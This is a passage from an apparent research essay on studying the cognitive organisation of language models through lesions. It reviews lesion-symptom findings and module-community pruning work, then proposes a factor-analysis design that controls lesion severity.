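Problems with meaning and grammar were most common after lesions to early layers, whereas problems with fluency and word forms were most common after lesions a little past the middle. Lesions in roughly the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues correlated the rates of different symptoms across depths, and the correlations averaged 0.52 for symptoms in the same clinical category and 0.23 for symptoms in different categories.

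General and specific factors together would produce this kind of pattern. But the categories may be correlated only because lesions at some depths do more harm of every kind. Roll and colleagues also used another language model to score the symptoms, and it may have tended to mark similar symptoms together.

The models' symptoms rarely clustered within individual responses. In 306 texts from people, 33 pairs of symptoms had a correlation above 0.2, compared with only three pairs in 255 texts from models. This may be partly because some symptoms were too rare in models to cluster. For instance, difficulty finding words appeared in 22.2% of people's responses but only 0.3% of the models'.

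Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, looked for groups of skills that depend on the same parts of a model. They listed the skills that each of many multiple-choice datasets requires, then used pruning to estimate how much each component of three Llama-based models mattered for each dataset. They combined these results to link skills to components, which they call modules whether or not each one serves a single ability. They then used an algorithm to find communities, or groups with unusually strong links.

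The communities of skills did not match familiar categories such as memory, language and social cognition, however heavily Bhandari and colleagues pruned the models. The communities of components had distinct mixtures of skills. But when the researchers trained only the components linked to a set of skills, accuracy improved no more than when they trained an equal number of random components, and less than when they trained all the components.

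These results count against the idea that a model's parts correspond to the categories psychologists use for people. They are weaker evidence against modules in general, because Bhandari and colleagues never measured a skill by itself. If two skills usually appear in the same datasets, this method will link them to the same components even if the model handles them separately. The training result is also indirect evidence, because a model may be able to learn a skill with components it did not previously use for that skill.

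### A design that controls severity

A direct study could use 30 tasks, six from each of five domains: grammar, stored facts, learning from examples, arithmetic and logic. The researcher would use one task from each domain to set lesion severity, four for the factor analysis, and one to test the result.

All the tasks should have the same answer format. In Wang and Bagci's experiments with random damage, writing an answer twice was typically about eight times as fragile as choosing it from a list. If the arithmetic tasks required written answers and the grammar tasks were multiple choice, the analysis might produce two factors that reflected only the formats.

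The lesions should include pruning, quantization, random noise and the removal of layers, heads and neurons, because an analysis based on only one kind of damage might miss a factor or find one that exists only for that kind. Cheng and colleagues found that as they pruned a family of small models more heavily, prediction error on mathematics and code rose along curves of similar shape, while error on question answering rose at some levels of pruning and fell at others. Under quantization, by contrast, losses appeared abruptly below a certain number of bits.

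A researcher who lesions particular parts of a model should lesion each one about equally often across the copies. Bair and colleagues sampled this way, removing each attention head from about the same number of copies. If they had tested every copy on all their tasks, they would have had a table of scores ready for factor analysis. Quantizing a whole model gives only a few different copies, but a researcher can make more by rounding a different group of matrices in each.

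To hold severity constant, the researcher would adjust each lesion until the copy's average score on the five tasks set aside for this purpose was, say, 70% of the intact model's. The researcher would leave out copies that could not be brought close to this level.

Matching severity forces a trade-off between the domains, much as removing exactly 100 neurons does. If the five domains depend on separate parts that are equally easy to damage, their losses should correlate at about −0.25, not zero. A correlation of 0.3 between arithmetic and logic would then be good evidence that the two share something the other domains do not.

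Matching severity also hides any general ability, because copies that have lost about the same amount overall can hardly differ in it. The researcher therefore needs another set of lesions matched for size but not for severity, such as the removal of 20 heads from different places. Each type of lesion in this set needs its own analysis, since removing 20 heads may do far more harm than removing 20 neurons, and analyzing the two together would bring back the general factor that comes from unequal damage.

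Different kinds of organisation should then produce different results.

| Organisation of the model | Lesions of equal size | Lesions of equal severity |
|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | A strong general factor | Little but noise |
| Separate parts for the five domains | Domain factors and no general factor | Domain factors |
| A shared mechanism and separate parts | A general factor and domain factors | Domain factors |

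Even with lesions of equal size, a general factor would not prove that the model has one shared mechanism. Thomson's sampling theory, in which abilities draw on overlapping sets of components, can predict the same result. The locations of the most harmful lesions could help to distinguish these explanations. A shared mechanism would be more likely if most of those lesions included the same few heads, like the "universal heads" that Bair and colleagues found, while overlapping sets of components would be the better explanation if the lesions were scattered throughout the model.

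Noise would be a greater problem among copies matched for severity, because the remaining differences between them would be smaller. If the true losses on each task have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and each test adds noise with a standard deviation of 3, a true correlation of 0.5 will be measured as about 0.37. The researcher would need hundreds of copies and long tests.

The remaining five tasks would test whether the factors apply beyond the tasks used to find them. Wang and Bagci tested their single dimension in a similar way, using four tasks to estimate how badly a model had been damaged and then predicting its accuracy on 12 others. Their predictions for pruned and quantized models were typically off by 11 or 12 percentage points, compared with 20 or 21 when they assumed that every ability declined equally.

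Domain-specific factors would have to predict performance better than a single general factor does. A grammar factor, for example, should improve predictions of how new damaged copies score on a held-out grammar task, but not on a held-out arithmetic task. The researcher could repeat the test with a type of damage left out of the original analysis. If the grammar factor predicted the effects of pruning but not of quantization, it would describe what pruning does to the model more than how the model organises grammar.
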